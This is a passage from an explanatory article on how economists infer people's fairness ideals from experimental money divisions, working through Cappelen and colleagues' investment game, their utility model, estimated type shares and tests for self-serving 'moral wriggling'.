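# Inferring which fairness principle people hold from their choices over distributions

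## Three ideas of a fair division, and what a choice can show

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with how a society should share out income, wealth and other goods. Philosophers argue over which principle is right. Economists also ask which principles people hold, and how many people hold each. They mostly study this through experiments in which participants divide real money. The experimenters vary how the money came about and infer the participants' principles from the divisions. An experiment that shaped the field had 96 participants, all first-year students at a Norwegian business school. By 2026 researchers had used the method with 65,000 people in sixty countries, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press notice for that study.

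Experimenters want to identify a person's fairness ideal, which is a rule for deciding what division would be fair, given who did what and how the money arose. People don't always live up to the ideal they hold. Someone may sincerely believe that half the money belongs to the other person and still keep most of it, and this gap between belief and behavior causes much of the difficulty in this field.

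### The ideals and their philosophical sources

Most of the experimental work uses three ideals from political philosophy, which Cappelen, Hole and colleagues turned into formulas in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*.

A strict egalitarian ("egalitarian" for short) holds that people should split the total equally, whatever the source of the inequality between them. The usual citation is *Equality and Liberty* (1985) by the philosopher Kai Nielsen, although Nielsen's own view was less strict. *Liberal and Socialist Egalitarianism* (Nielsen 1990) restates it. A society of great material abundance would first provide public goods, protect its productive capacity, meet people's differing needs, and respect just entitlements, and would then divide what remained equally. Nielsen also wanted contribution and desert "accounted for", so it is not obvious that he would split the proceeds of unequal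 work equally, as the simplified strict egalitarian in the experiments would.

A libertarian, in this literature, holds that people should keep what they produced or won, even where luck decided it. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that a distribution is just, however unequal, if people got their holdings through rightful acquisition and voluntary transfer. Experimenters simplify this view too. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016) describes its version as an interpretation of one libertarian idea, non-interference, and under that version even a lottery winner who produced nothing should keep the winnings.

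The liberal egalitarian stands between these two, holding that differences are fair only when they result from people's own choices rather than from factors outside their control. The economist John Roemer developed such a theory in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), which separates a person's effort from their circumstances. Roemer (2002) describes the aim of policy as making a person's final condition depend as far as possible on effort alone. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as a circumstance. *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer 2024) leaves that decision to the researcher, who then sorts people into groups with roughly equal circumstances and holds them responsible only for their effort.

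### One sum of money, three fair shares

Suppose two people each freely choose how much money to invest in a project, and chance sets each person's rate of return, the number that multiplies the investment. Person 1 invests 200 at a return of 4 and produces 800. Person 2 invests 100 at a return of 2 and produces 200. The total to divide is 1,000.

Write *q* for a person's investment, *a* for the return and *X* for the total. Then Cappelen and colleagues define person 1's fair share as follows:

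- strict egalitarian: *X* / 2 = 500
- libertarian: *a*₁*q*₁ = 4 × 200 = 800
- liberal egalitarian: *q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂) × *X* = (200 / 300) × 1,000 ≈ 667

On the liberal egalitarian view, person 1 deserves twice as much of the total as person 2 because person 1 chose to invest twice as much. Person 1's money quadrupled and person 2's doubled by chance, so the returns affect only the size of the total, not how the two people share it. If both had invested the same amount, they would get the same income.

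This is a reasonable reading of liberal egalitarianism, but another is possible. One could give each person what they would have produced at the lower return (400 and 200) and split the remaining 400, which is due to luck, equally. Person 1 would then get 600. This formula would also give two people who made the same choice the same income, so the general principle does not settle which formula is right. The experiments need one definite number, and the proportional rule provides one.

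To compare divisions, experimenters often use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from national income statistics. For two people it reduces to the gap between their incomes divided by the total. An equal split scores 0, and a division that leaves one person with everything scores 1. (The textbook Gini coefficient for two people cannot exceed one half; this form doubles it.) The three fair divisions of the 1,000 come out like this:

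| Fairness ideal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 333 | 0.33 |
| Libertarian | 800 | 200 | 0.6 |

The measure is convenient, but it doesn't show who has the larger share, so a division that gave person 2 the 800 would also score 0.6. It also measures distance from equality, which only a strict egalitarian would equate with distance from fairness. A libertarian would consider the equal division, which scores 0, unfair. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Attitudes to inequality* that national Gini figures, which measure total inequality, are likewise a poor guide to how much unfairness people see where many regard some inequalities as fair.

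### The meritocrat

Many later experiments replace the liberal egalitarian with a meritocrat, who accepts inequality that reflects performance and rejects inequality that reflects luck. The two disagree about whether inequality due to talent is fair, but some experiments can't distinguish them.

In the 2016 experiment by Almås and colleagues, pairs of online workers complete a task, after which one worker has six dollars and the other has nothing. A lottery decides who gets the money in some pairs, and in others it goes to the more productive worker. A meritocrat would divide the money equally after the lottery but give the more productive worker the larger share. A worker may be quick at recognising codes because she tried hard, or because she has sharp eyes and a good memory that she did nothing to acquire. A liberal egalitarian who counts talent as a circumstance would not want to reward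 the part of her output that comes from eyesight and memory, whereas a meritocrat would reward all of it.

If chance sets the returns in the 1,000 example, a meritocrat can reward only the investments, and so can agree with the liberal egalitarian that person 1 should get 667. Now suppose that person 1 earned a return of 4 by being cleverer with money. The whole 800 then reflects performance, so a meritocrat can accept that person 1 keeps all of it. A liberal egalitarian who regards cleverness as unchosen would still give them 667.

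The literature uses these labels loosely. The 2022 review by Almås and colleagues calls the middle position in the original investment experiment "meritocratic", while the original paper called it "liberal egalitarian". The six-dollar experiment also defines a meritocrat less precisely. The people dividing the money did not learn how much the two workers differed in output, so they could not work out a proportional share, and any division that favoured the more productive worker was compatible with meritocracy. The share of "meritocrats" in one study and the share of "liberal egalitarians" in another therefore cannot be assumed to estimate the same quantity without checking how the people whose money was being divided differed.

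### The dictator game, with and without work

The basic experiment is the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money between themselves and somebody else. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous. A dictator has no such reason, so if dictators give money away anonymously, they care about something besides their own income.

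In the standard version, the experimenter provides the money and neither player has earned it. Such a windfall can't separate the ideals, because they all recommend an equal split. The strict egalitarian favors half each regardless, the liberal egalitarian finds no difference in choices that could justify anything else, and the libertarian finds that neither player produced anything. Nielsen also recommends an equal split, because he thinks it is the fair starting point when one knows nothing about the people concerned. So when a dictator keeps 700 of a 1,000 windfall, we learn something about how much fairness matters to her compared with her own income (her fairness weight), but nothing about which ideal she holds.

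A libertarian could regard the windfall as the dictator's property, since she controls it. Cappelen and colleagues treat the equal split as "rather uncontroversial" in this case, which is probably right but still an assumption. The assumption is most plausible when the rules make the money common to both players from the start. In the lottery version of the six-dollar experiment, the money already belongs provisionally to one worker, and a libertarian, as defined in these experiments, leaves it with that worker.

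If the players first invest or work, and the dictator then divides what they have produced together, the three ideals can point to three different divisions, as they do for the 1,000. Giving person 1 half would be fair under all three ideals if the money were a windfall, but because the players produced it, 500 is fair under only one.

Even so, a single division may not show which principle a person holds. Suppose person 1 is the dictator and keeps 800. He could be a libertarian taking exactly his fair share, a liberal egalitarian taking 133 more than he thinks fair, or a strict egalitarian taking 300 more than he thinks fair. Telling these apart requires more choices, in situations that differ in suitable ways, and assumptions about how people trade fairness against money.

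Person 1 is a stakeholder here, someone whose own payment depends on the division they choose. Experimenters can avoid the problem by recruiting a spectator, who divides real money between others and gains nothing from the choice. In the six-dollar experiment, the spectator could leave the workers' earnings as they were or move any whole number of dollars from one worker to the other. If moving the money costs the workers nothing, a spectator has little reason to choose any division except the one she thinks is fair.

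That makes the spectator's choice easier to interpret, but Cappelen and colleagues object that people with no stake never have to show that they would act on the ideal they endorse, and that their answers may shift a good deal with the wording of the task. A spectator who sends three dollars to each worker gives up none of her own money. Only a choice in which she has a stake can help show whether she would do the same with money she could have kept.

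### Why economists don't simply ask

It would be much easier to ask the question in a survey, but one problem is that respondents can profess a demanding principle without affecting anyone. The spectator experiments partly address this problem, because two real workers receive whatever the spectator decides.

A more serious problem is that opinions about inequality in society mix principles with beliefs. Almås and colleagues give the example of the United States and Scandinavia. Americans might oppose redistribution because they find larger inequalities fair. But they might also hold the same meritocratic view as Scandinavians and believe that income in their own country mostly reflects productivity, not luck. Or they might think that redistribution wastes more money there. The policies people support, and the tax systems they live under, would look the same in all three cases. In an experiment,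 everyone can face the same division, with the same information about where the inequality came from and what it costs to remove, so any remaining difference in choices is much better evidence of a difference in principle.

Developers now also train AI systems on such choices, for instance on players' votes between rules for sharing the proceeds of an investment game. The training data include the choices but not the principles behind them, so the systems have the same inference problem as the economists.

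Self-interest is the most familiar of three recurring obstacles to inferring people's fairness ideals from their choices. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu consider someone who endorses a meritocratic division as a spectator but rejects it once her own money is involved. She may have changed her ideal, or she may hold the same ideal but give it less weight. They regard the problem of inferring both the ideal and its weight from behaviour as largely unresolved, despite two decades of work.

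Uncertainty about the facts makes it harder to infer people's principles from their choices, even when they have no stake in the outcome. Suppose a spectator sees that one worker earned more than another but does not know why. If she divides the money equally, she may be a strict egalitarian or a meritocrat who suspects that the difference was luck. Most experimenters remove this doubt by stating the cause, but people are rarely told the cause when they judge a salary or a tax.

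The remaining obstacle is that some people may hold no single principle. Fehr and Wu think many people are probably drawn to several ideals, and that the framing or institutional setting of a problem affects which one they favor. Some choices also fit none of the standard ideals. For example, a spectator might give the winner of the lottery four dollars and the loser two. A strict egalitarian or a meritocrat would have given three to each, and a libertarian would have left the winner with six. Almås and colleagues classify such choices as "Other". The spectator may be compromising between two principles, following one the experimenters did not think of, or undecided.

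## When a choice reveals a principle: the theory

A person's choices can reveal her fairness ideal only if she faces situations in which the ideals disagree. In the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, each player invested up to 200 in a game, at a randomly assigned rate of return of 2 or 4. Paired players could therefore differ in their investments, their rates of return, both or neither. The table gives an example of each case, with the amount that would be fair for person 1 under each ideal.

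| Situation | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same investment, same return | 200 at 4 | 200 at 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Different investment, same return | 200 at 4 | 100 at 4 | 1,200 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Same investment, different return | 200 at 4 | 200 at 2 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Both differ, high investor has high return | 200 at 4 | 100 at 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
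| Both differ, high investor has low return | 200 at 2 | 100 at 4 | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |

If the players are identical, everyone wants an equal split. If only the investments differ, luck plays no part, so the liberal egalitarian and the libertarian both want the larger investor to have more. If only the returns differ, the liberal egalitarian agrees with the strict egalitarian on an equal split, because both players made the same choice.

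When investments and returns both differ, what a choice reveals can depend on which player had the higher return. In the 1,000 example the larger investor had it, and the three ideals give three different answers. In the last row the smaller investor had it, and his 100 at a return of 4 produces 400, the same as the other player's 200 at a return of 2. A libertarian lets each player keep 400, which is also the equal split, so an experimenter who used only situations like this one could not tell a libertarian from a strict egalitarian. If the returns were 2 and 5 instead, the smaller investor would have produced 500, and the libertarian and the strict egalitarian would choose different splits.

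### The average offer

We can't infer people's ideals from the average amount they give away. Suppose two libertarians each propose a division of the 1,000. Person 1, who produced 800, thinks it fair to offer 200, and person 2, who produced 200, thinks it fair to offer 800. Their offers average 500. Two liberal egalitarians would offer 333 and 667, which also average 500, and two strict egalitarians would offer 500 each. In general, if both people think *m* is the fair amount for person 1 to receive and *X* is the total, person 1's fair offer is *X* − *m* and person 2's is *m*, so the two offers average *X*/2 whatever *m* is.

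Real offers average well below half, which is evidence of how strongly people favor themselves. We can learn what they think is fair only from how their offers change with the investments and returns.

The argument assumes that people hold the same ideal whichever side of the division they are on. If the lucky tended to become libertarians and the unlucky strict egalitarians, person 1 would offer 200 and person 2 would offer 500, so even sincere offers would average only 350.

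### Trading fairness against money

To get from choices to ideals, one needs an account of how far people depart from what they think is fair. Cappelen and colleagues assume that a person chooses the division that maximizes

*V* = λ*y* − β(*y* − *m*)² / (2*X*)

Here *y* is the amount she keeps, *X* is the total, and *m* is the amount her ideal assigns to her. λ and β are the weights she puts on income and fairness. The first term grows by the same amount with every unit she keeps. The second is the discomfort of departing from the fair division. Because the departure is squared, taking 200 too much is four times as bad as taking 100 too much.

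One more unit of money is always worth λ to her. Its cost in fairness is β(*y* − *m*)/*X*, which is zero at the fair amount and rises as she takes more. She stops when the cost has caught up with the gain:

*y*\* = *m* + λ*X*/β

Dividing by *X* shows that the share she keeps equals the share she thinks is fair plus a fixed markup, λ/β. Someone with a markup of 10 percentage points keeps 60% when she thinks half is fair and 77% when she thinks two thirds is fair. (If the sum exceeds 100%, she keeps everything.) Because the markup is the same in every situation, any change in the share she keeps must come from a change in what she thinks is fair, which makes it possible to infer her fairness principle from her choices.

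The formula gives values for the three readings of person 1, who keeps 800 of the 1,000. If he is a strict egalitarian, his markup is 0.3 and β/λ is about 3.3. If he is a liberal egalitarian, β/λ is 7.5. If he is a libertarian, he has no markup, which in this model means that he cares only about fairness. The data determine only the sum of the fair share and the markup, which can be divided between the two in many ways.

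A second choice can distinguish the strict egalitarian from the liberal egalitarian. If both players invest 200, with returns of 4 and 2, they produce 1,200 in total. Both egalitarians now consider 600 fair, but they add different markups to it and so choose different amounts.

| If person 1, who kept 800 of 1,000, is a ... | β/λ | Fair amount out of 1,200 | He will keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 3.3 | 600 | 960 |
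| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 600 | 760 |
| Libertarian | no limit | 800 | 800 |

Some pairs of situations can't distinguish all the principles. In the second and third rows of the first table, the total is 1,200 and person 1 has the high return. If he keeps 960 in both situations, he may be a strict egalitarian with a markup of 0.3 or a libertarian with a markup of 0.13. For each of these types, the fair amount doesn't change between the two situations, so neither has a reason to change his choice, while a liberal egalitarian would change his.

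Choices between identical players, like choices over a windfall, can't separate the ideals directly, but they can be used to measure the markup. If both players invest 200 at a return of 4, a fair-minded person thinks 800 of the 1,600 is hers, and anything she keeps beyond that is markup. The three candidates who kept 800 of the 1,000 would here keep 1,280, 1,013 and 800, which are much further apart than 960, 760 and 800.

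Principles are hardest to infer for people who keep everything. In the 1,000 example, a strict egalitarian keeps everything if his β/λ is 2 or less, a liberal egalitarian if it is 3 or less, and a libertarian if it is 5 or less. If someone takes the whole sum every time, we can't tell which ideal he holds, if any, however many of these choices we observe.

All this depends on the squared term. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, consider an alternative in which discomfort rises in proportion to the distance from the fair amount. The gain and the discomfort from each extra unit are then constant, so a person takes either exactly her fair amount or everything. Person 1, who kept 800 of the 1,000, must then be a libertarian, and nobody should keep 960 of the 1,200. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Anja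 Kurki, whose linear formula did not allow a compromise between fairness and self-interest and so could not cleanly separate the ideal from its weight. The curved version seems the better description, since many people do choose something in between. But the exact curve is an assumption, and a different one would change the numbers in the table above.

### Models that look only at final payoffs

The best-known models of fairness in economics have no place for an ideal of this kind. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike having less than others and also, to a lesser degree, dislike having more. With two people, a person's utility is

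own payoff − α × (amount by which she is behind) − κ × (amount by which she is ahead)

where α and κ measure how much she minds each. If she is ahead and hands over one unit, she loses one unit and closes the gap by two. She will therefore split a fixed sum equally if κ is above one half and keep all of it if κ is below one half.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin argue that people care less about gaps between payoffs than Fehr and Schmidt suppose, and more about raising the total and helping whoever has least. In their formula, a person maximizes a weighted average of her own payoff and the other person's, and the weights depend on which of them is ahead. Fehr and Charness recount that in one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, half the participants gave up 25 of their own 400 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750, which anyone who disliked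 being behind would have refused to do.

However, neither formula contains the investments or the returns. Suppose again that both players invest 200 and earn returns of 4 and 2. A meritocrat would consider 600 fair for person 1 if chance set the returns, but could accept 800 if person 1 earned the higher return by skill. The possible final payoffs are the same in both cases, so a person who cared only about final payoffs would have to choose the same division in both. Neither formula can therefore express a concern for how the inequality arose, whatever the values of α and κ or the weights.

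Charness and Rabin's model also has a term that lowers the weight on someone who has misbehaved, meaning someone who has pursued their own interest at others' expense. Investing little or drawing a low return does not count as misbehavior in this sense.

Fehr and Schmidt had good reason to treat equality as the standard, since they wanted to explain experiments in which participants enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about one another, and get their roles at random. They also wrote that the right standard of comparison in a given setting is ultimately an empirical question. One can see Cappelen and colleagues as taking up that question by replacing equality with a standard that depends on what each person did.

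There is one way in which an inequality-averse person might appear to reward investment. Investing costs money, and in the 1,000 example person 1 put in 100 more than person 2. To leave both players equally well off after these costs, Fehr and Charness's calculation would give person 1 a share of

1/2 + (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / (2*X*) = 0.5 + 100/2,000 = 0.55

or 550. They take this as a sign that inequality aversion already includes a notion of merit. That seems generous. The extra 50 compensates person 1 for being 100 out of pocket, and an inequality-averse person would pay the same compensation if he had lost the 100 through a hole in his pocket.

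Leaving out a person's fairness ideal can also lead researchers to misjudge that person's motives. A libertarian who produced 800 and keeps 800 gives away only a fifth of the total, so an economist who assumes that fairness means equality will judge him mostly selfish. Fehr and Charness think that researchers make this mistake too often with people who do not share. Conversely, a libertarian who produced 200 and hands over the other 800 would seem very generous. Algorithms that learn a welfare function from people's choices are subject to the same errors if they receive only the final payoffs.

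### Noise

The calculations so far assume that people choose exactly the amount that suits them best. In the 2007 experiment, participants chose multiples of 50, and two of them made choices that did not fit the formula under any of the three ideals. Cappelen and colleagues therefore add a random amount to the utility of every option and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. With the random distribution they use, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power *V*, so better options are more likely to be chosen, but every option has some chance.

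λ now matters separately from β. If both doubled, the best division would stay where it was, but the person would choose it more reliably.

Noise makes any single choice much weaker evidence. The liberal egalitarian who should keep 760 of the 1,200 has to round to 750 or 800, and the libertarian would also keep 800. If the amounts are in Norwegian kroner and the noise is as large as Cappelen and colleagues estimate, the liberal egalitarian is only about 14% more likely to choose 750 than 800. The strict egalitarian should keep 950, but he is less than three times as likely to choose 950 as 800. Each participant made only two divisions, so it would be rash to assign a principle to any of them. Moreover, 75 of the 96 offered less than every ideal required, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall was markup.

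Cappelen and colleagues instead estimate how common each ideal is in the whole group. They calculate how probable a person's choices would be if she held a given ideal with a given fairness weight β. They average this probability over all possible weights, using a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of β, and then over the three ideals in proportion to their type shares. They then find the type shares, the distribution of β and the value of λ that make everybody's choices most probable. This method can estimate that, say, four in ten participants are strict egalitarians, but it doesn't identify which ones.

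Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to prove formally that the data can identify all these quantities at once. They rely on having two choices from each person and a good spread of situations, with similar numbers from each of the four classes. They also assume that fairness weights have the same distribution in all three types. If libertarians cared less about fairness than strict egalitarians do, the procedure could attribute some of the difference in weights to a difference in ideals. When they tried more general distributions and other forms of the discomfort term, the type shares moved by no more than a few percentage points, which is reassuring about those particular assumptions.

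### Ideals that are not on the list

The estimates also depend on which ideals the researchers consider. The estimated shares must add up to 100%, so the model has to assign everyone, probabilistically, to the ideals on the list. When Cappelen and colleagues dropped the liberal egalitarian ideal, the estimated share of strict egalitarians rose from 44% to 67% and that of libertarians from 18% to 33%. The model also fitted the data much worse, which showed the researchers that something was missing, but this check works only for ideals that someone has thought to include.

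An inequality-averse person who counts investment costs thinks 550 of the 1,000 is fair. If she keeps 800, her markup is 0.25. When investments are equal, she thinks 600 of the 1,200 is fair and, with the same markup, keeps 900. None of the three standard types would make both choices. The strict egalitarian comes closest, so a researcher using the standard list would probably classify her as a strict egalitarian.

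A person who thinks the fair share is the midpoint between an equal split and what each player produced would cause a different error. In the 1,000 example she thinks 650 is fair, which is hard to tell apart from the liberal egalitarian's 667, although she doesn't distinguish between choice and luck. Equal investments would make the two people easier to tell apart, because she would then think 700 of the 1,200 is fair, while the liberal egalitarian would think 600 is. Again, this helps only if the researcher has allowed for such a person.

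Fehr and Charness call the three given ideals "a strong assumption" and want methods that infer each individual's standard of fairness from the data. Fehr and Wu go further and call assuming a fixed set of ideals a "conceptual bottleneck". They suspect that the setting affects which ideal a person applies. If so, even a complete list of ideals would not be enough.

### Inferring the ideal and its weight together

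Fehr and Wu complain that most existing experiments either remove self-interest, and so cannot measure the weight, or include it and cannot separate the weight from the ideal. This criticism is slightly unfair to the 2007 model, which estimates both. But the model estimates them for a population, using a fixed list of ideals and assuming that each person keeps the same ideal throughout. There is no generally accepted way to estimate both for individuals without such assumptions.

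One of several proposed designs has the same person divide money first as a spectator and then as a stakeholder. Suppose she gives 667 of the 1,000 to person 1 when she has no stake, and keeps 800 when she is person 1. A liberal egalitarian ideal with a β/λ of 7.5 accounts for both choices. If that account is right, then in a further choice where the investments are equal, she should keep about 760 of the 1,200. If she keeps 960 instead, something is wrong with the account. Of the three ideals, only strict egalitarianism, with a markup of 0.3, would then fit both of her choices as a stakeholder, so her ideal may have changed once her own money was involved.

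Fehr and Charness warn that studying only spectators might overstate how much fairness ideals matter for behavior. Some people give fairness no weight when they have a stake but still choose a division as spectators, and such a study would count their ideals like anyone else's.

Fehr and Wu also want researchers to estimate the ideal and the weight jointly, allowing both to differ between settings and roles. They want researchers to measure the same people repeatedly in settings that vary in framing, self-interest and strategic interaction. This is sensible if ideals shift, but it needs far more data. If the ideal and the weight can both change from one choice to the next, a second choice adds two new unknowns and doesn't help to identify the first two. Each person would therefore have to make several choices within each setting.

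Another proposal is to vary the procedure that produces a division while holding the division fixed. Someone who objects to receiving 400 of the 1,200 may accept it after a neutral person has applied the same rule to everyone and explained it. None of the three ideals covers who decided or how, so a model built on them would have to treat the shift from objecting to accepting as a change in the fairness weight or as noise.

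The most ambitious aim is to infer people's fairness ideals without starting from a list. The formula of Cappelen and colleagues suggests how this could work. We can't tell from a stakeholder's behavior alone whether she is a strict egalitarian with a markup of 0.1 or sincerely believes that she always deserves 10 percentage points more than an equal share. But suppose people think half is fair when the two players are identical. If a woman keeps 60% in that situation, her markup is 0.1. If she then keeps 650 of the 1,000 in a different situation, she must consider 550 fair, and we have learned this without listing 550 in advance.

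If her choices were noisy, she would have to face each situation many times. The method also relies on the formula's untested assumption that her markup is constant. We could check the inference by asking her to divide the same 1,000 between two strangers. If she gives person 1 about 550, the inference holds up. If she gives him 667, either her ideal changed when she no longer had a stake or her markup is not constant, and we cannot tell which from these two choices.

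## Experiments in which people divide money they have a share in

The 96 students in the 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues each started with 300 Norwegian kroner, then worth about 50 dollars. A random draw gave each student a rate of return of 2 or 4. The students then chose to invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games, played with different partners, and kept whatever they did not invest.

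After investing, both players in a game proposed a division of what they had produced together. A second random draw picked one proposal from one of the two games to determine the payment. Investing was therefore risky, because the partner's proposal might leave the investor with nothing. The accounting office paid the students by code number, so neither the researchers nor the other students could see how much each student had taken. The average payment was 447 kroner for about 40 minutes, when most of these students could have earned about 100 kroner an hour elsewhere.

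A software fault spoiled the data for one pair in one game, which left 190 usable divisions. In 44 of them the two players had the same investment and return, in 50 they differed only in investment, in 54 only in return, and in 42 in both.

Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, putting 200 into one game and 100 into the other. So when a player who had invested 200 met one who had invested 100, the two had usually invested the same total and only split it differently between the games. Cappelen and colleagues consider the investment a genuine choice, since some students did hold money back, but the difference between 200 and 100 is a weak reason to think one player deserves more. A student who worked this out might split the money equally because she thought both players had contributed equally, and the model would classify her as a strict egalitarian.

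### What the students offered

The average offer was 27.1% of the total, or 229 kroner, slightly more than people usually give in dictator games without production. Of all offers, 31% left the other player with nothing and 27% were exactly half. The most generous student offered 75%.

The share of equal offers, 27%, does not measure the share of strict egalitarians. Some equal offers came from identical players, for whom all three ideals recommend an equal split, and many strict egalitarians probably offered less than half because they also wanted the money.

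### From offers to type shares

The researchers used the method outlined earlier, which statisticians call a mixed logit model, to separate these motives. "Logit" refers to the formula that gives the probability of each choice, and "mixed" refers to the averaging over unobserved ideals and fairness weights.

The estimated share of people holding each fairness ideal comes mainly from comparing the four kinds of situation. When the players are identical, the ideals agree, so the divisions show how much people favor themselves. If the larger investor tends to keep more when only the investments differ, some people must be rewarding investment, and the size of the effect indicates how many. If the player with the higher return tends to keep more when only the returns differ, some people must be libertarians.

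The best-fitting mix was 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 96 students. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 26% to 61%, 21% to 55% and 5% to 31%, so it is unclear whether strict or liberal egalitarians were more common.

The evidence is much clearer on whether the model needs all three ideals. Cappelen and colleagues re-estimated it three times, leaving out a different ideal each time. The last column of the table, calculated from their log likelihoods, shows how much less probable the students' choices become when each ideal is left out.

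| Ideal left out | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Choices less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 38.1% | 18.4% | |
| Strict egalitarian | | 72.5% | 27.5% | 15 trillion |
| Liberal egalitarian | 67.4% | | 32.6% | 6 trillion |
| Libertarian | 51.3% | 48.7% | | 500,000 |

These factors look so large because they multiply over 190 choices. Dropping either egalitarian ideal makes the average choice about 15% less probable, and dropping the libertarian ideal makes it about 7% less probable. If an ideal described nobody, dropping it would rarely reduce the probability of all the choices together by more than a factor of about seven. Libertarians are the smallest group, and dropping their ideal worsens the fit least, but the reduction is still larger than that.

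If the estimates are right, a majority of the students (the 56.5% who were liberal egalitarians or libertarians) cared how much the other player had invested. A model in which people simply dislike unequal payoffs can't account for that. But the confidence interval for the share of strict egalitarians extends above one half, so it is less certain that a majority cared about investment than that many did.

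The model also estimates how strongly the students cared about fairness. The median student would keep about 13 percentage points more than she thought fair, or about 63% if she thought half was fair. About 35% of students gave fairness so little weight that their best choice was to keep everything, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the other 30% compromised between fairness and money.

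The type shares changed little in most of the robustness checks. They again moved by no more than a few percentage points when the researchers tried other formulas for the strict and liberal egalitarian ideals, and when they left out the 11 students who had held money back.

### Why no student gets a label

These shares describe the group and can't show which ideal a particular student holds, mainly because 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. Each ideal can explain such an offer by assuming that the student kept a different amount beyond their fair share, and one more noisy choice will seldom be enough to tell which ideal is the right one.

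The problem is worse for the students who care least about fairness. The model assigns everyone an ideal, including the 35% for whom keeping everything is the best choice. Their ideals hardly affect what they do, so the data contain almost no information about those ideals, and the model in effect assumes that these students have the same mix of ideals as everybody else. One could instead treat egoists as a fourth type with no ideal and let the fairness weights differ between the other types. That might produce a very different mix, conceivably one with hardly any strict egalitarians. The robustness checks varied the shape of the distribution of weights but did not test this alternative.

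### Picking whichever principle pays

The estimates also assume that each student applied the same ideal in both games. A student could instead apply the libertarian ideal when her return was high and the strict egalitarian ideal when it was low. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang call this kind of behavior "moral wriggling", in which people use the ambiguity of a situation to favor themselves while still appearing fair.

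Cappelen and colleagues tested whether students chose whichever fairness ideal earned them the most. They compared the 44 divisions between identical players, where every ideal gives each player 50%, with the other 146, where a student who always chose the most profitable ideal could have justified keeping 59.3% on average. If every student did this, the average share kept should have been about nine percentage points higher in the 146 divisions. It was two points higher (73% compared with 71%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

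A referee pointed out that the test might understate wriggling, because nobody can keep more than 100%. Someone with a markup of 30 points keeps 80% when she thinks half is fair. If she thinks 80% is fair in one game and 20% in the next, she keeps 100% and then 50%, an average of only 75%. So without wriggling, the share kept should have fallen slightly in the ambiguous situations, and even a small rise might be meaningful evidence of wriggling. The researchers replied that about 30% of the students kept everything in both kinds of situation, so the ceiling did not seem to matter more in one than in the other.

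The test's more basic weakness is its lack of power. A two-point difference with that p-value implies a standard error of around three points, so the true rise could have been as large as eight points. Since 30% of the students had no room to keep more, universal wriggling would probably have produced a rise of only six or seven. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that some students may have wriggled but that there is little reason to think it was common enough to invalidate the analysis. The second claim is less certain than the first, because the data are compatible both with no wriggling and with a great deal of it.

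The researchers also checked for a more stable self-serving bias, in which people with high returns sincerely adopt the ideal that favors them. If this were common, a model that assumes the same mix of ideals for everyone should fit badly when the low-return and high-return groups are examined separately. It fitted both acceptably (p = 0.55 for low returns and 0.18 for high returns). This is a fairly weak test, though, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same choices.

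### Time, talent and price

Skill played no part in the investment game, so the game can't show whether people think talent deserves a reward. In *Responsibility for what?*, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden (2010) replaced the investment with work. A participant's contribution depended on working time, productivity and a price, and the researchers estimated which of these factors participants held each other responsible for.

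An invented example shows why three factors are more informative than two. Suppose person 1 works 60 minutes, produces 2 units a minute and gets a price of 3 per unit, which makes 360. Person 2 works 40 minutes, produces 1 unit a minute and gets a price of 1 per unit, which makes 40. If each person's fair share is proportional to whatever they are responsible for, the total of 400 divides as follows.

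| People are responsible for | Closest ideal | Fair amount for person 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strict egalitarian | 200 |
| Working time | Liberal egalitarian who counts talent as a circumstance | 240 |
| Working time and productivity | Meritocrat | 300 |
| Working time, productivity and price | Libertarian | 360 |

A design with only investments and returns cannot distinguish the principles in the two middle rows. With three factors, researchers can in principle estimate them separately, but the fair amounts are closer together, so noise makes the principles harder to tell apart.

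The researchers also compared business students at different stages of their education, and final-year students with former students who had worked for a few years. These comparisons can show whether views differ with education or work, but education or work may not be the cause, because people choose whether to stay in a degree and which job to take.

### How the mix changes with age

Adults in these experiments distinguish between achievement and luck, and disagree about whether inequality due to luck is fair. In *Fairness and the Development of Inequality Acceptance*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2010) studied when this pattern develops. They recruited 486 children, from fifth grade (about age ten) to the end of high school, at 20 randomly chosen schools in and around Bergen. Nearly two thirds of the invited children took part, and the area is close to the Norwegian average in income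 and education, so the sample is far more representative than a group of first-year business students.

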